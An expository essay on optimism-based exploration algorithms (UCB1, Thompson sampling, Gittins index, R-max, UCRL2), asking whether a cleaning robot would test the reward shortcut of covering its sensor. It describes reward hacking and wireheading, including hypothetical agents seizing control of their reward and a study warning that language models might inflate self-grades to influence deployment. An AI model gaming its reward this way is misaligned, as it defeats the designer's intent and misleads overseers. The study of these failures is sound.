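# Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty: How Exploration Algorithms Value Untried Actions, and Whether They Would Test Known Reward Shortcuts

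## Exploration, untried actions and reward shortcuts

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a rule for choosing actions when their results are partly uncertain. An agent that follows the rule acts as if each uncertain option were as good as the evidence still allows, and drops that assumption only when experience contradicts it. The rule belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Many of the exploration algorithms that theorists understand best rely on it. The rule is awkward when the score is imperfect because, until the agent tries it, a way of getting a high score without doing the task is also an uncertain option that might turn out to be very good.

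A reinforcement learning system consists of an agent and an environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment (for a robot, where it is and what is around it), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also lists a value function and, optionally, a model of the environment, which the agent can use to predict an action's effects before taking it.

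Reward measures a single step and value measures the long run. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect from there onwards. A robot that stops to charge its battery earns nothing for a while, but the charging station has a high value because a full afternoon of work follows. Most methods also discount the future. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for only γ^k of its size, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise is then the expected value of

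G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. As γ approaches 1, distant consequences weigh more.

The agent starts out ignorant of the rewards, and usually of the consequences of its actions too. It can exploit what it knows by taking the action with the highest estimated value, or explore by taking another action to learn more. An agent that only exploits may settle permanently on a mediocre action, because it never collects the evidence that would correct a low estimate of a better one. The simplest remedy is to act on the best estimate most of the time and pick a random action with some small probability ε. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a fixed ε is wasteful because the agent keeps trying every action at a constant rate, including the ones it has good reason to think are bad. More selective methods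 add an exploration bonus to each action's estimated value. The bonus is large when the agent has little experience with the action.

### A cleaning robot with three options

For example, a cleaning robot might receive a reward of 1 at each step if its dirt sensor registers a clean floor and 0 otherwise. If the robot has cleaned for 100 steps and received a reward of 1 on 60 of them, it would estimate that cleaning yields an average reward of 0.6 per step.

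The agent could also take two actions it has never tried. It could cover the sensor, having read that a covered sensor gives a reward of 1 at every step, or it could open an unmarked door, about which it knows nothing.

In its simplest form this is a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of a fixed set of options and its choice doesn't affect what they yield later. With γ = 0.9, cleaning forever is worth about 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Covering the sensor forever is worth 10 if the text is right, which is the maximum possible because no step can yield more than 1. The door could be worth anything from 0 to 10.

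### Observed reward and intended reward

The designer of the robot wanted clean floors. The robot receives numbers from a sensor. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this gap a formal description. In their model every state s has a true reward, which is the intended reward, and a corruption function C that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

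observed reward(s) = C_s(intended reward(s)).

The agent sees only the output of C. In most states, C returns the number unchanged. In the state "sensor covered", it returns 1, whatever the floor looks like.

A reward shortcut is a way of getting high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. Random noise in the reward would have averaged out over many laps, but this error was systematic, so each additional lap gave the agent more evidence that circling earned a high reward.

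| Action | Times taken | What the robot has to go on | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 60 rewards of 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Cover the sensor | 0 | a text about covered sensors | 1, if the text is right | 0, since the floor stays dirty |
| Open the door | 0 | nothing | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 |

Gaps of this sort are hard to design away. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank two policies in opposite order. Their example is a household robot and three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it earns 1 point for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner values these at 1 and 2. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom, no such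 reversal exists, even though the reward still leaves out the kitchen. That result depends on the robot having only a few policies to choose from, each a fixed list of rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that once every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. A single pair of policies is enough to make them hackable, however unlikely the agent is to arrive at either. So some change of policy would almost certainly increase an imperfect reward at the expense of the real goal, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a given agent would make that change.

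### Regret depends on which reward one counts

Theorists usually judge an exploration algorithm by its regret, the reward lost compared with always having acted in the best way. If the best action yields μ* per step on average, the regret after T steps is

Regret(T) = T·μ* − (total reward collected).

Every learner has some regret, since it has to find out which action is best. A good algorithm keeps total regret growing so slowly that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

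For the cleaning robot, the answer depends heavily on which reward goes into the formula. If the text about the sensor is right, the best action yields an observed reward of 1 per step, so the robot could have earned 100 over 100 steps. It earned 60, so its regret is 40. In intended reward, covering the sensor is worth nothing, so the robot has lost nothing by leaving it alone. Keeping the sensor covered for those 100 steps would have earned about 60 less intended reward than cleaning.

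Everitt and colleagues count regret in intended reward. The standard guarantees for exploration algorithms count the reward that the agent receives, because they assume that there is only one kind. Suppose an algorithm comes with a proof that its average regret goes to zero, and suppose the door does not happen to yield 1 per step as well. That algorithm must end up covering the sensor on nearly every step. The proof contains no mistake. It simply concerns the number from the sensor. (Matters get more complicated when the environment contains a trap, a situation from which the agent cannot return to the options it had before.)

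### Untried and unknown

The robot has never covered the sensor or opened the door, but it is uncertain only about what opening the door would do. It can predict the result of covering the sensor without trying it, just as most people know what touching a live power line would do without having touched one.

An agent can know something about an untried action because it has read about it, as the robot has, or because it can predict the effect from a model of the world. For example, a robot that has read nothing but has a decent model of how its sensor measures reflected light might infer that a white cap over the lens would register as a spotless floor. An agent may also have no information about an action, as with the door.

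Some algorithms ignore this distinction. A common type of exploration bonus depends on how many times the agent has taken an action, which is zero for both the sensor and the door. Other algorithms depend entirely on the distinction. A Bayes-optimal agent, for example, maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, including the value of what it would learn, so it needs initial beliefs. Murphy mentions experience with other tasks and the knowledge in a language model as possible sources. Regret-minimising methods usually do not need initial beliefs, which Murphy considers an advantage because nobody has to specify them and the agent can adapt to changes that nobody modelled. However, a text about sensors then has no effect on what the agent does unless the designer finds a way to incorporate it, for example by narrowing the range of rewards that the algorithm treats as possible.

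Information often makes an exploring agent safer. For example, an agent that has read about power lines can rule out the hopeful guess that touching one is rewarding. But information about a reward shortcut can encourage the agent to take it. The robot has read that covering the sensor yields the highest possible reward, which may be true of the observed reward. If it took the text seriously, it would have more reason to cover the sensor than to open the door. Knowing that the designer wanted clean floors would hold it back only if something in the agent gave that knowledge weight.

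### Three questions about the sensor

"Would the robot cover its sensor?" is really three questions, and they can have different answers for the same robot.

One question is whether the learning algorithm forces the test. Random exploration does so in the crudest way. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the robot picks "cover the sensor" by chance about once in 30 steps, and has about a 3 per cent chance of not picking it in 100 steps. Neither the text nor the robot's goals, if it has any, affect this. Optimistic algorithms also lead to the test, by assigning the untried action a high value so that the robot chooses it as the best available.

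Another question is whether the agent would plan the test. Suppose a robot has no built-in randomness or optimism and simply maximises expected reward. It gives the text a probability p of being right, and expects a reward of 0 if the text is wrong. Covering the sensor then has an expected reward of p on the next step, which beats cleaning if p is above 0.6. If the robot also counts the value of what it would learn from trying, as a Bayes-optimal agent does, a lower probability is enough. This exploration comes from the agent's own beliefs, whereas in a regret-minimising algorithm the designer builds it in. A theorem about the algorithm therefore does not settle what the planner would do, and a planner may well run a test that no algorithm requires.

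The remaining question is whether the agent's learned goals would make it decline to test the shortcut. The planner above is assumed to want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents will mostly want something else. In his example, whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can, its trainer presses a button that delivers reward. The AI comes to understand what the button does but has never pressed it. Turner thinks training has strengthened whatever in the network leads to putting trash away, and nothing that aims at the button itself. He adds that an intelligent agent of this kind would avoid pressing the button because it would foresee that doing so would change its goals and lead to less trash being put away. A later note restricts the essay to policy gradient methods, which make sampled actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed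 them.

If a random number generator outside the agent's control drives exploration, the robot will eventually cover its sensor however little it cares about the reward, and the resulting reward may then change its later behaviour. If exploration depends on the agent's own choices, its learned goals can keep it from ever covering the sensor, so the algorithm never receives the data that would have changed those goals. Turner relies on this second possibility. An AI that tried every action at least once "would quickly kill itself", he writes, so real agents will not explore that way, and the theorems on convergence to the reward-maximising policy do not apply to them.

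Proofs, arguments, small experiments and studies of language models all bear on these questions, with different strengths. Proofs are the firmest, within their assumptions. Everitt and colleagues, for instance, proved that if any reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy. They pair each environment with a mirror image in which the intended rewards are reversed but the agent observes the same numbers. The theorem no longer applies once a designer can vouch for the sensor in some states. Arguments about idealised agents apply more widely but are less secure. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that learns its goal from rewards may conclude that the goal was the sending of the reward itself, since no observation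 can refute this. It would then have an incentive to take control of the reward. Whether training produces such an agent is a separate question. In small experiments, the researcher can write down the intended reward, inspect the agent's estimates and repeat the run thousands of times. The results show clearly what one algorithm does in one toy world, but give little basis for guessing how often a large system would do the same. Language models are large systems in wide use, and they resemble the robot that has read about its sensor, since their training text describes reward shortcuts. But their developers mostly train them with policy gradient methods, so their behaviour is weak evidence about optimistic algorithms, and a finding may not hold for the next generation of models. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studied models that grade their own work and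 found that separating the grades from the reward removed the immediate incentive to inflate them "within current model scales". It also warned that models aware of their situation might learn to inflate their grades anyway, for example to influence decisions about deployment.

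## How algorithms value an action that has never been tried

In the cleaning robot's bandit problem, no action has lasting effects. The robot can therefore judge each action by its average reward alone, and a bad experiment reduces its reward for only one step. Optimism is easiest to justify under these conditions.

The problem is older than machine learning. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) saw no objection to using data, "however meagre, as a guide to action required before more can be collected". *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces Thompson sampling to this work, which concerned the choice between two treatments in clinical trials. The method assigns each treatment with the probability that it is the better one, given the results so far. Researchers largely ignored the idea for decades.

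Herbert Robbins proposed a cruder rule in 1952. The agent takes whichever of two actions has the higher average reward so far, except at steps fixed in advance, when it must take a particular action regardless of the averages. These forced steps never end, but they become rarer, so the average reward still approaches that of the better action. Lai and Robbins (1985) pointed out in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* that the best schedule for these steps depends on the unknown rewards. They replaced the schedule with upper confidence bounds, which are deliberately high estimates of each action's average reward, calculated from the data. They also proved that no learner that does well on every problem can keep its regret below a certain multiple of the logarithm of the number of steps.

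### The UCB1 index

Lai and Robbins's bounds were hard to compute. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a much simpler version called UCB1, which they adapted from work by Agrawal in 1995. At each step the agent calculates an index for every action and takes the action with the highest one:

index = x̄ + √(2 ln t / n)

Here x̄ is the action's average reward so far, n is the number of times the agent has taken it, and t is the total number of steps so far. The second term is the exploration bonus.

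The bonus comes from a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average of random numbers is likely to stray from its true mean μ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality gives

P(x̄ ≤ μ − a) ≤ e^(−2na²).

The designer sets a small limit on the probability that x̄ + a falls below the action's true mean reward, then solves for a. UCB1 uses a limit of t⁻⁴ at step t. Setting e^(−2na²) equal to t⁻⁴ gives 2na² = 4 ln t, so a = √(2 ln t / n). At step 100, the probability that a given action's index is too low is at most one in 100 million.

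The proof uses an error probability as small as t⁻⁴ because the number of times the agent has taken an action, n, depends on earlier rewards. This makes n random, so the proof has to allow for every value it might have. Comparing two actions at step t involves up to t² combinations of counts. With an error probability of t⁻⁴ for each, these probabilities still add up to a small constant over all steps.

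The bonus halves when the agent has taken an action four times as often. It also grows slowly with t, so the index of a neglected action creeps upwards. (Subtracting the bonus would give a lower confidence bound, which cautious algorithms use.)

For an action that the agent has never taken, n is 0, so the formula divides by zero and the bonus is infinite. The inequality also supports an infinite bonus. When n = 0, its right-hand side is 1 whatever a is, so no finite bonus protects against underestimating the action. Auer and colleagues avoid the division by having the agent take every action once at the start. If the designer knows that rewards never exceed 1, an index of 1 would also work, because it is the highest value that the evidence allows.

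### The robot under UCB1

A robot that ran UCB1 from the beginning would cover its sensor within the first three steps. Suppose instead that the designer switches the robot to UCB1 after it has cleaned for 100 steps and received a reward of 1 on 60 of them. The index for cleaning is

0.6 + √(2 ln 100 / 100) ≈ 0.6 + 0.30 = 0.90.

Covering the sensor and opening the door both have an infinite index, so the robot tries both before it cleans again. It would do the same if indices were capped at 1.

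If the text about covered sensors were wrong and covering the sensor gave no reward, the robot's average for that action would be 0, and the action's index would be just the bonus. The index would be about 3.0 after one try. After 11 tries it would be 0.93, still above cleaning's index of 0.91 at that point. After 12 tries it would drop to 0.89, and the robot would return to cleaning. If the door gave no reward either, the robot would try both the sensor and the door 12 times each.

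The robot would keep covering its sensor occasionally, because ln t keeps growing. If we ignore the door and assume that cleaning continues to give an average reward of 0.6, the robot would have covered its sensor about 45 times by step 10,000 and about 75 times by step 1,000,000.

If the text is right, every test yields a reward of 1, so the index for covering the sensor always stays above 1. The index for cleaning starts at 0.90 and rises only with the logarithm of t, so it does not overtake the index for covering until around step 14,000. A robot that had cleaned for 100 steps would therefore cover its sensor for almost 14,000 steps in a row. It would then clean once, because UCB1's optimistic estimate for cleaning would by then be the higher of the two.

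### Why optimism keeps regret low

Auer and colleagues proved that the regret of UCB1 grows only logarithmically. Suppose an action is worse than the best one by a gap Δ in average reward. UCB1 picks it only when its index is at least as high as the best action's index. One possible cause is bad luck: the best action's index has fallen below its true mean, or the worse action's average exceeds its true mean by more than the bonus. The choice of t⁻⁴ makes such errors very rare. Otherwise, the agent must have tried the worse action so few times that twice its bonus is still larger than Δ. Over T steps, that is impossible once

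n ≥ 8 ln T / Δ².

The agent therefore takes the worse action at most about 8 ln T / Δ² times on average, plus a constant of about 4. Each time, it loses Δ in expected reward, so the regret from that action is at most 8 ln T / Δ plus a constant. For a worthless sensor trick with Δ = 0.6, the theorem's upper bound is about 311 tries in a million steps, well above the earlier estimate of 75.

An agent that tries an action because of an optimistic estimate either earns a high reward or observes low rewards that bring the action's index down. This correction depends on observed reward, so it fails for reward shortcuts. Every step with a covered sensor yields a high observed reward, which confirms the optimistic estimate. The argument holds only if taking an action reveals its quality, and covering the sensor reveals nothing about that action's intended reward.

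Optimism also undervalues actions whose only benefit is information about other actions. Suppose the robot could send its owner a photograph of the floor and get back an honest verdict, but no reward. After a dozen or so tries, UCB1 would seldom send another photograph, even though the owner's verdict is the only thing in this example that could reveal the covered sensor.

### Posterior sampling

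Thompson's method requires the agent to have beliefs about each action's average reward. When rewards are either 0 or 1, a beta distribution is a convenient way to represent these beliefs. It is written Beta(α, β) and has mean α/(α + β). Each reward of 1 adds one to α, and each reward of 0 adds one to β. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) starts with Beta(1, 1), under which every average between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

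At each step the agent draws one possible average reward for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. An action it knows little about has a wide distribution, which sometimes produces a very high draw. This leads the agent to try uncertain actions, as optimism would, without a bonus.

Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions. The agent has tried the first two 1,000 times each, earning 600 and 400 rewards, and the third five times, earning 2 rewards. Posterior sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each action is the best.

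For the cleaning robot, 60 rewards in 100 steps change Beta(1, 1) to Beta(61, 41). What the robot does next depends on its starting belief about the sensor. The table does not include the door.

| Starting belief about covering the sensor | Expected reward per step | Chance of covering it on the next step | UCB1 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): no information | 0.5 | 40% | infinite |
| Beta(9, 1): the text is probably right | 0.9 | 99% | infinite |
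| Beta(1, 9): the text is probably wrong | 0.1 | 0.04% | infinite |

Each percentage is the probability that the draw for the sensor exceeds the draw for cleaning, θ. A uniform draw exceeds θ with probability 1 − θ, and the mean of θ is 61/102, so the robot covers the sensor with probability 41/102, or 40.2 per cent. A draw from Beta(9, 1) exceeds θ with probability 1 − θ⁹, which averages 98.8 per cent over the robot's beliefs about cleaning. For a draw from Beta(1, 9), the probability is (1 − θ)⁹, which averages 0.044 per cent, or about once in 2,300 steps.

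The door shows the difference between an untried action and an unknown one. If the robot has no information about opening the door or covering the sensor, it picks each 32 per cent of the time. If it believes the text about the sensor and knows nothing about the door, it covers the sensor 89 per cent of the time, opens the door 10 per cent and cleans less than 1 per cent. UCB1 would treat the door and the sensor alike in both cases.

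So posterior sampling uses what the robot has read, while UCB1 ignores it. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) calls the ability to encode domain knowledge as a starting belief an important benefit of posterior sampling. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) likewise stresses that the method works with any starting belief. But if the text about the sensor is accurate, a robot that believes it will almost certainly test the shortcut, and the sceptical robot keeps cleaning only because it wrongly doubts the text.

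The chance of another test then changes quickly with the results. If the algorithm starts with a uniform belief, the chance falls from 40 to 16 per cent after one test without a reward, and to 7 per cent after a second. If the first test gives a reward, the chance rises to 64 per cent.

Scepticism delays the first test but does not prevent it. As the robot keeps cleaning and its estimate of cleaning's value settles at 0.6, the chance of a test at each step falls from 0.044 per cent towards 0.4⁹, or about 0.026 per cent. It falls no further because cleaning provides no evidence about covering the sensor. Over 10,000 steps, the robot is more than 90 per cent likely to cover its sensor at least once.

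An upper-confidence-bound method can also use starting beliefs. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes Bayes-UCB, whose index is a high quantile of the agent's belief, such as the value that the true average has only a 1/t probability of exceeding at step t. At step 100, this index is about 0.71 for cleaning. For the sensor, it is 0.99 under the uniform belief and almost 1 if the robot trusts the text, so the robot tests the sensor in either case. Under the sceptical belief, the sensor's index is 0.40, and the robot keeps cleaning for several thousand steps before that index slowly rises above the one for cleaning. UCB1 therefore differs from the other two methods in that it cannot use a starting belief.

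With uniform starting beliefs and K actions, posterior sampling has expected regret of at most order √(KT ln T) over T steps, whatever the true reward probabilities are. *Thompson Sampling for Unimodal Bandits* (2021) credits Agrawal and Goyal with showing that the method's regret also matches Lai and Robbins's lower bound in the long run.

### Starting values, random exploration and the Gittins index

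A designer can also make an agent optimistic without a bonus or beliefs by starting every action with a high estimate. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate and averages in the real rewards as they arrive. For example, the designer could set the starting estimate for covering the sensor as the average of ten imaginary rewards of 1. If covering the sensor earns no real reward, its estimate falls to 10/17, or 0.59, after seven tries, and the robot goes back to cleaning. R-max extends a similar idea to environments where actions lead to new situations.

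Optimistic starting values encourage exploration only for a while. UCB1's bonus for an action grows while the action goes unused, but an optimistic estimate that has fallen stays low until the action is tried again, so the agent may permanently abandon a good action that has bad luck early on. With ordinary starting values, this happens even sooner. Russo and colleagues simulated an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate, with three actions that pay off 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. It sometimes settled on the worst one. If that action paid off on the first two steps, the agent never had a reason to try the others, whose estimates were still 0.5.

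Random exploration avoids getting stuck, but with a fixed ε it keeps trying poor actions at the same rate. With ε = 0.1, the robot covers its sensor about once in 30 steps, or about 333 times in 10,000 steps and 33,000 times in a million, even if covering it never earns a reward. UCB1 covered it 45 and 75 times over the same periods. Auer and colleagues note that regret grows in proportion to time when ε is fixed. They proved that shrinking ε in proportion to 1/t restores logarithmic regret, but the designer then has to know a lower limit on the gap between the best and second-best actions. In their experiments, on seven problems with two or ten actions, this version usually did best when they tuned it well, but its performance deteriorated rapidly when they didn't. A variant of UCB1 that estimates the variance of the rewards did about as well in most cases without tuning, though they could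 not prove a regret bound for it.

UCB1 is meant to do well whatever the rewards turn out to be, whereas the Gittins index helps a Bayes-optimal agent find its best plan. Computing that plan directly means working through an enormous number of possible histories. *Bandit theory, part I* (2016) explains that the Gittins index theorem greatly reduces this work when the actions are independent, because the agent can then score each action separately and take the one with the highest score.

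An action's Gittins index is the guaranteed payment λ per step that would make the agent indifferent between two offers: taking λ forever, or trying the action with the right to switch to λ later. Suppose the robot believes that covering the sensor pays 1 at every step with probability p, and otherwise never pays. A single test settles the matter. Setting the two offers equal gives

λ/(1 − γ) = p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p)γλ/(1 − γ), so λ = p / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

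A robot that gives more weight to future reward needs less confidence in the text for a test to be worthwhile. If cleaning is worth exactly 0.6 per step, a robot that looks only at the next step would test the sensor only when p exceeds 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the sensor's index is higher than cleaning's whenever p exceeds about 0.13, and with γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.015.

But a Bayes-optimal agent may also never test an action. With the sceptical Beta(1, 9) belief and γ = 0.9, cleaning forever is worth 6. Even if one test revealed the true average reward for covering the sensor, testing would be worth only about 0.1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5, because the chance of finding anything better than cleaning is so small. Since cleaning teaches the robot nothing about that reward, it will make the same choice at every later step. A robot with the same beliefs that used posterior sampling would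 probably have covered its sensor within a few thousand steps.

Discounting accounts for much of this difference. Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* considers agents that maximise total undiscounted reward over N steps, and shows that rules based on upper confidence bounds become optimal as N grows, including by the Bayesian standard. With enough steps remaining, looking for a better action is worth the reward lost in the search, even if finding one is unlikely.

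### Why a good learner keeps sampling actions that look worse

Lai and Robbins's lower bound shows that no uniformly good learner can keep regret low without all this testing. A learner is uniformly good if, on every problem in some class, its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T. This condition excludes rules such as "always clean", which has zero regret if cleaning is best but regret that grows in proportion to T if anything else is better.

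Lai and Robbins proved that, as T grows, a uniformly good learner must take each inferior action at least about

ln T / I(p, q)

times on average. For rewards of 0 or 1, p is the inferior action's average, q is the best action's average, and

I(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, that an action's average reward is p rather than q. If the average reward is 0.6 for cleaning and 0.1 for covering the sensor, I is 0.55, and a million steps require about 25 tests of covering the sensor. If covering the sensor has an average reward of 0.5 instead, I is 0.02 and about 680 tests are required. The theorem describes the limit of very large T, so these figures are only a guide.

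The proof compares two worlds. In the actual one, cleaning gives an average reward of 0.6 and covering the sensor gives 0.5. The rival world is identical except that covering the sensor gives slightly more than 0.6, so only the results of covering the sensor can distinguish the two. Suppose the learner covers it fewer than (1 − δ) ln T / I times, for some small δ. The same low rewards would then occur in the rival world with a probability of roughly T^−(1−δ) or more. Covering the sensor so rarely in that world causes regret proportional to T, so the expected regret there is at least of the order of T^δ, a power of T, which a uniformly good learner cannot have. The learner therefore has to keep testing the sensor in the actual world to avoid failing too often in the rival one.

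UCB1 tests more than the theorem requires. For a gap of 0.1, it is guaranteed to need at most about 800 ln T tries, whereas the lower bound is 49 ln T. Auer and colleagues narrowed the difference with a more complicated algorithm, UCB2, but no refinement can remove the logarithmic growth.

However, the theorem doesn't limit how long a learner can wait before trying an action. A learner could clean for the first billion steps, then switch to UCB1, and still be uniformly good, because the definition concerns only the long run. We therefore can't use the lower bound to predict whether a robot with a working life of a few thousand steps would cover its sensor.

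How much a learner must test an action also depends on which worlds are possible. Lai and Robbins assume that for any possible average reward, a slightly higher one is possible too. Suppose instead that the designer fits a circuit that caps the reward at 0.5 whenever the lens is dark, and the learning algorithm takes this limit as given. Then covering the sensor is worse than cleaning at 0.6 in every possible world, and a uniformly good learner need never test it. UCB1 with that action's index capped at 0.5 would leave the sensor uncovered as long as the index for cleaning stayed above 0.5. Known links between actions can also reduce the testing required, because results from one action are then evidence about another. Looser assumptions increase it, and if the designer cannot put any limit on how noisy the rewards are, no uniformly good learner achieves logarithmic regret.

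A sceptical starting belief is weaker than a restriction of this kind. Beta(1, 9) makes a high reward from the sensor improbable but still possible, so posterior sampling eventually tests the sensor. A belief that assigned zero probability to any average reward above 0.5 would stop the tests, and if that belief were wrong, the robot would never detect the error.

If the maximum possible reward is 1 and covering the sensor always gives 1, cleaning is not better in any rival world. Unfortunately, this means the lower bound doesn't force a robot with a covered sensor to try cleaning again, although it does force a robot that is cleaning to keep testing the sensor.

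## Optimism when actions lead to new situations

In a bandit problem, the agent can take any action at any step, but a real cleaning robot has to travel to reach some of its options. Suppose the tape for covering its sensor is in a cupboard nine steps from the dirty floor, and the unmarked door is at the end of another corridor. The robot must give up several steps of cleaning before it can try either. UCB1 can't account for the value of such a trip, because it scores each action by the reward that follows immediately, and a step along a corridor gives no reward. An optimistic agent therefore needs to plan how to reach what it hasn't tried.

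The standard model for such problems is a finite Markov decision process, with S states and A actions. Taking action a in state s gives a reward with average r(s, a) and moves the agent to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). Both depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent knows which state it is in but has to learn the rewards and transition probabilities. It keeps a separate record for each state-action pair, such as "at the cupboard, cover the sensor".

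### R-max

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) gave the first formal justification of optimism for problems of this kind with their algorithm R-max. They designed it for games against an opponent, and a Markov decision process is the special case in which the opponent has only one move.

The agent starts with a model that contains every real state and one imagined state. In the model, every action in a real state pays the maximum possible reward, Rmax, and leads to the imagined state. Every action there pays Rmax again, and the agent never leaves. The agent then repeats three steps:

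1. It computes the plan that would earn the most over the next T steps if the model were true.
2. It follows the plan and records the rewards it receives and the states it reaches.
3. Once it has tried a state-action pair K times, it marks the pair as known, replaces the imagined transition with the frequencies it has observed, and makes a new plan.

T is the mixing time of the best policy, the number of steps before that policy's average reward settles to within ε of its long-run level. An agent that doesn't know T can try T = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

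An R-max agent always follows the plan it calculates to be best, with no exploration bonus or randomness. It explores because its model assigns the maximum reward to unknown pairs. Brafman and Tennenholtz's main lemma shows that, for any small α, the agent's plan for the next T steps either earns an average reward within α of the best possible or has a probability of at least α/Rmax of reaching an unknown pair.

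The proof is short if the model is exactly right about the known pairs. Rewards in the model are never lower than the real ones, so the plan is worth at least as much in the model as the best policy is worth in reality. The model and reality differ only along paths that include an unknown pair, and the average reward on such a path can differ by at most Rmax. If these paths have a total probability below α/Rmax, the plan's real value is within α of its value in the model, and therefore within α of the best policy's real value. A second lemma covers the small errors in the agent's estimates for known pairs.

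There are only SA pairs, and each becomes known after K tries, so the agent can't keep finding unknown pairs forever. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward comes within 2ε of the best after a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

The R-max proof sets K, the number of tries of each pair, to at least (4·S·T·Rmax/ε)³, which is polynomial but can be very large. For a house with 20 states, T = 100, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 500 trillion. Anyone who runs R-max on a real problem has to choose a much smaller K and give up the formal guarantee.

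R-max simplified an earlier algorithm, E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). In an unknown state, an E3 agent takes the action it has tried least often there. In a known state, it computes two plans, one to earn as much reward as possible within the known part of the environment and one to leave the known part. It follows the first plan if that earns close to the best achievable reward, and the second otherwise. The basic version needs to be given the best achievable reward in advance, though Kearns and Singh later remove this requirement. R-max merges the two plans into one by making it look rewarding to leave the known part.

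### How far the robot would walk

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, analysed a version of R-max for discounted reward. Until the agent has tried a state-action pair m times, it values that pair at the highest possible total discounted reward, which is 1/(1 − γ) if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.95, an unknown pair is worth 20 and cleaning forever is worth 0.6/0.05 = 12. If the robot already knows the corridors, an unknown pair that is d steps away, with no reward along the way, is worth 20 × 0.95^d. The robot therefore leaves the dirty floor and walks to the cupboard if it is nine steps away, where the value is 12.6, but stays and cleans if it is ten steps away, where the value is 11.97.

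| Discount factor γ | Cleaning forever | Unknown pair | Longest unpaid walk to an unknown pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 10 | 4 steps |
| 0.95 | 12 | 20 | 9 steps |
| 0.99 | 60 | 100 | 50 steps |

The robot would walk exactly as far to open the unmarked door, because R-max, like UCB1, does not use what the robot has read about covered sensors. If the unmarked door is closer, the robot opens it first. If the corridors are also unknown, R-max values each step along them at 20 as well, and the robot explores them before it reaches either door.

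Suppose m is 5, and each try at covering the sensor takes one step and leaves the robot at the cupboard. The action keeps its value of 20 through the first four tries, even if none of them gives any reward. After the fifth, the robot replaces the optimistic value with one based on what it has observed.

If covering the sensor paid 0 each time, the robot drops it. Walking back to clean is worth 12 × 0.95⁹, or about 7.6, and covering the sensor once more would only delay the return. The whole trip took 23 steps, which would have earned about 13.8 if the robot had spent them cleaning. The robot never repeats the experiment, because this version of R-max uses only the first m results for each pair. (UCB1, by contrast, would return to the sensor from time to time.)

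If covering the sensor gave a reward of 1 each time, its value is now 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20, the same value the robot had assumed. The robot therefore stays at the cupboard permanently. The door is still unknown, but having to walk there lowers its value below 20, so the robot never opens it. Once the robot finds a shortcut that gives the maximum reward, it stops both exploring and cleaning.

A designer can make R-max less optimistic by giving each state-action pair its own ceiling in place of 20. Strehl and colleagues allow this provided the ceiling is never below the pair's true value. If the designer knows that covering the sensor is worth at most 10, the robot won't go to the cupboard. But true value here is measured in observed reward. If a covered sensor really gives a reward of 1 at every step, the true value of covering it is 20, and no lower ceiling is valid. A designer could still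 set the ceiling to 10 because a covered sensor leaves the floor dirty, and the robot would keep cleaning, but the proof would no longer apply.

### UCRL2 and the diameter

R-max changes its estimate for a pair all at once, on the last of the required tries. UCRL2, introduced in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), narrows its estimates gradually, as UCB1 does. The agent keeps a confidence interval around the average reward of each pair and a similar margin around its transition probabilities. Together these define a set of plausible worlds. The agent finds the plausible world in which it could earn the most, along with the best policy for that world. It follows that policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some pair, then recalculates.

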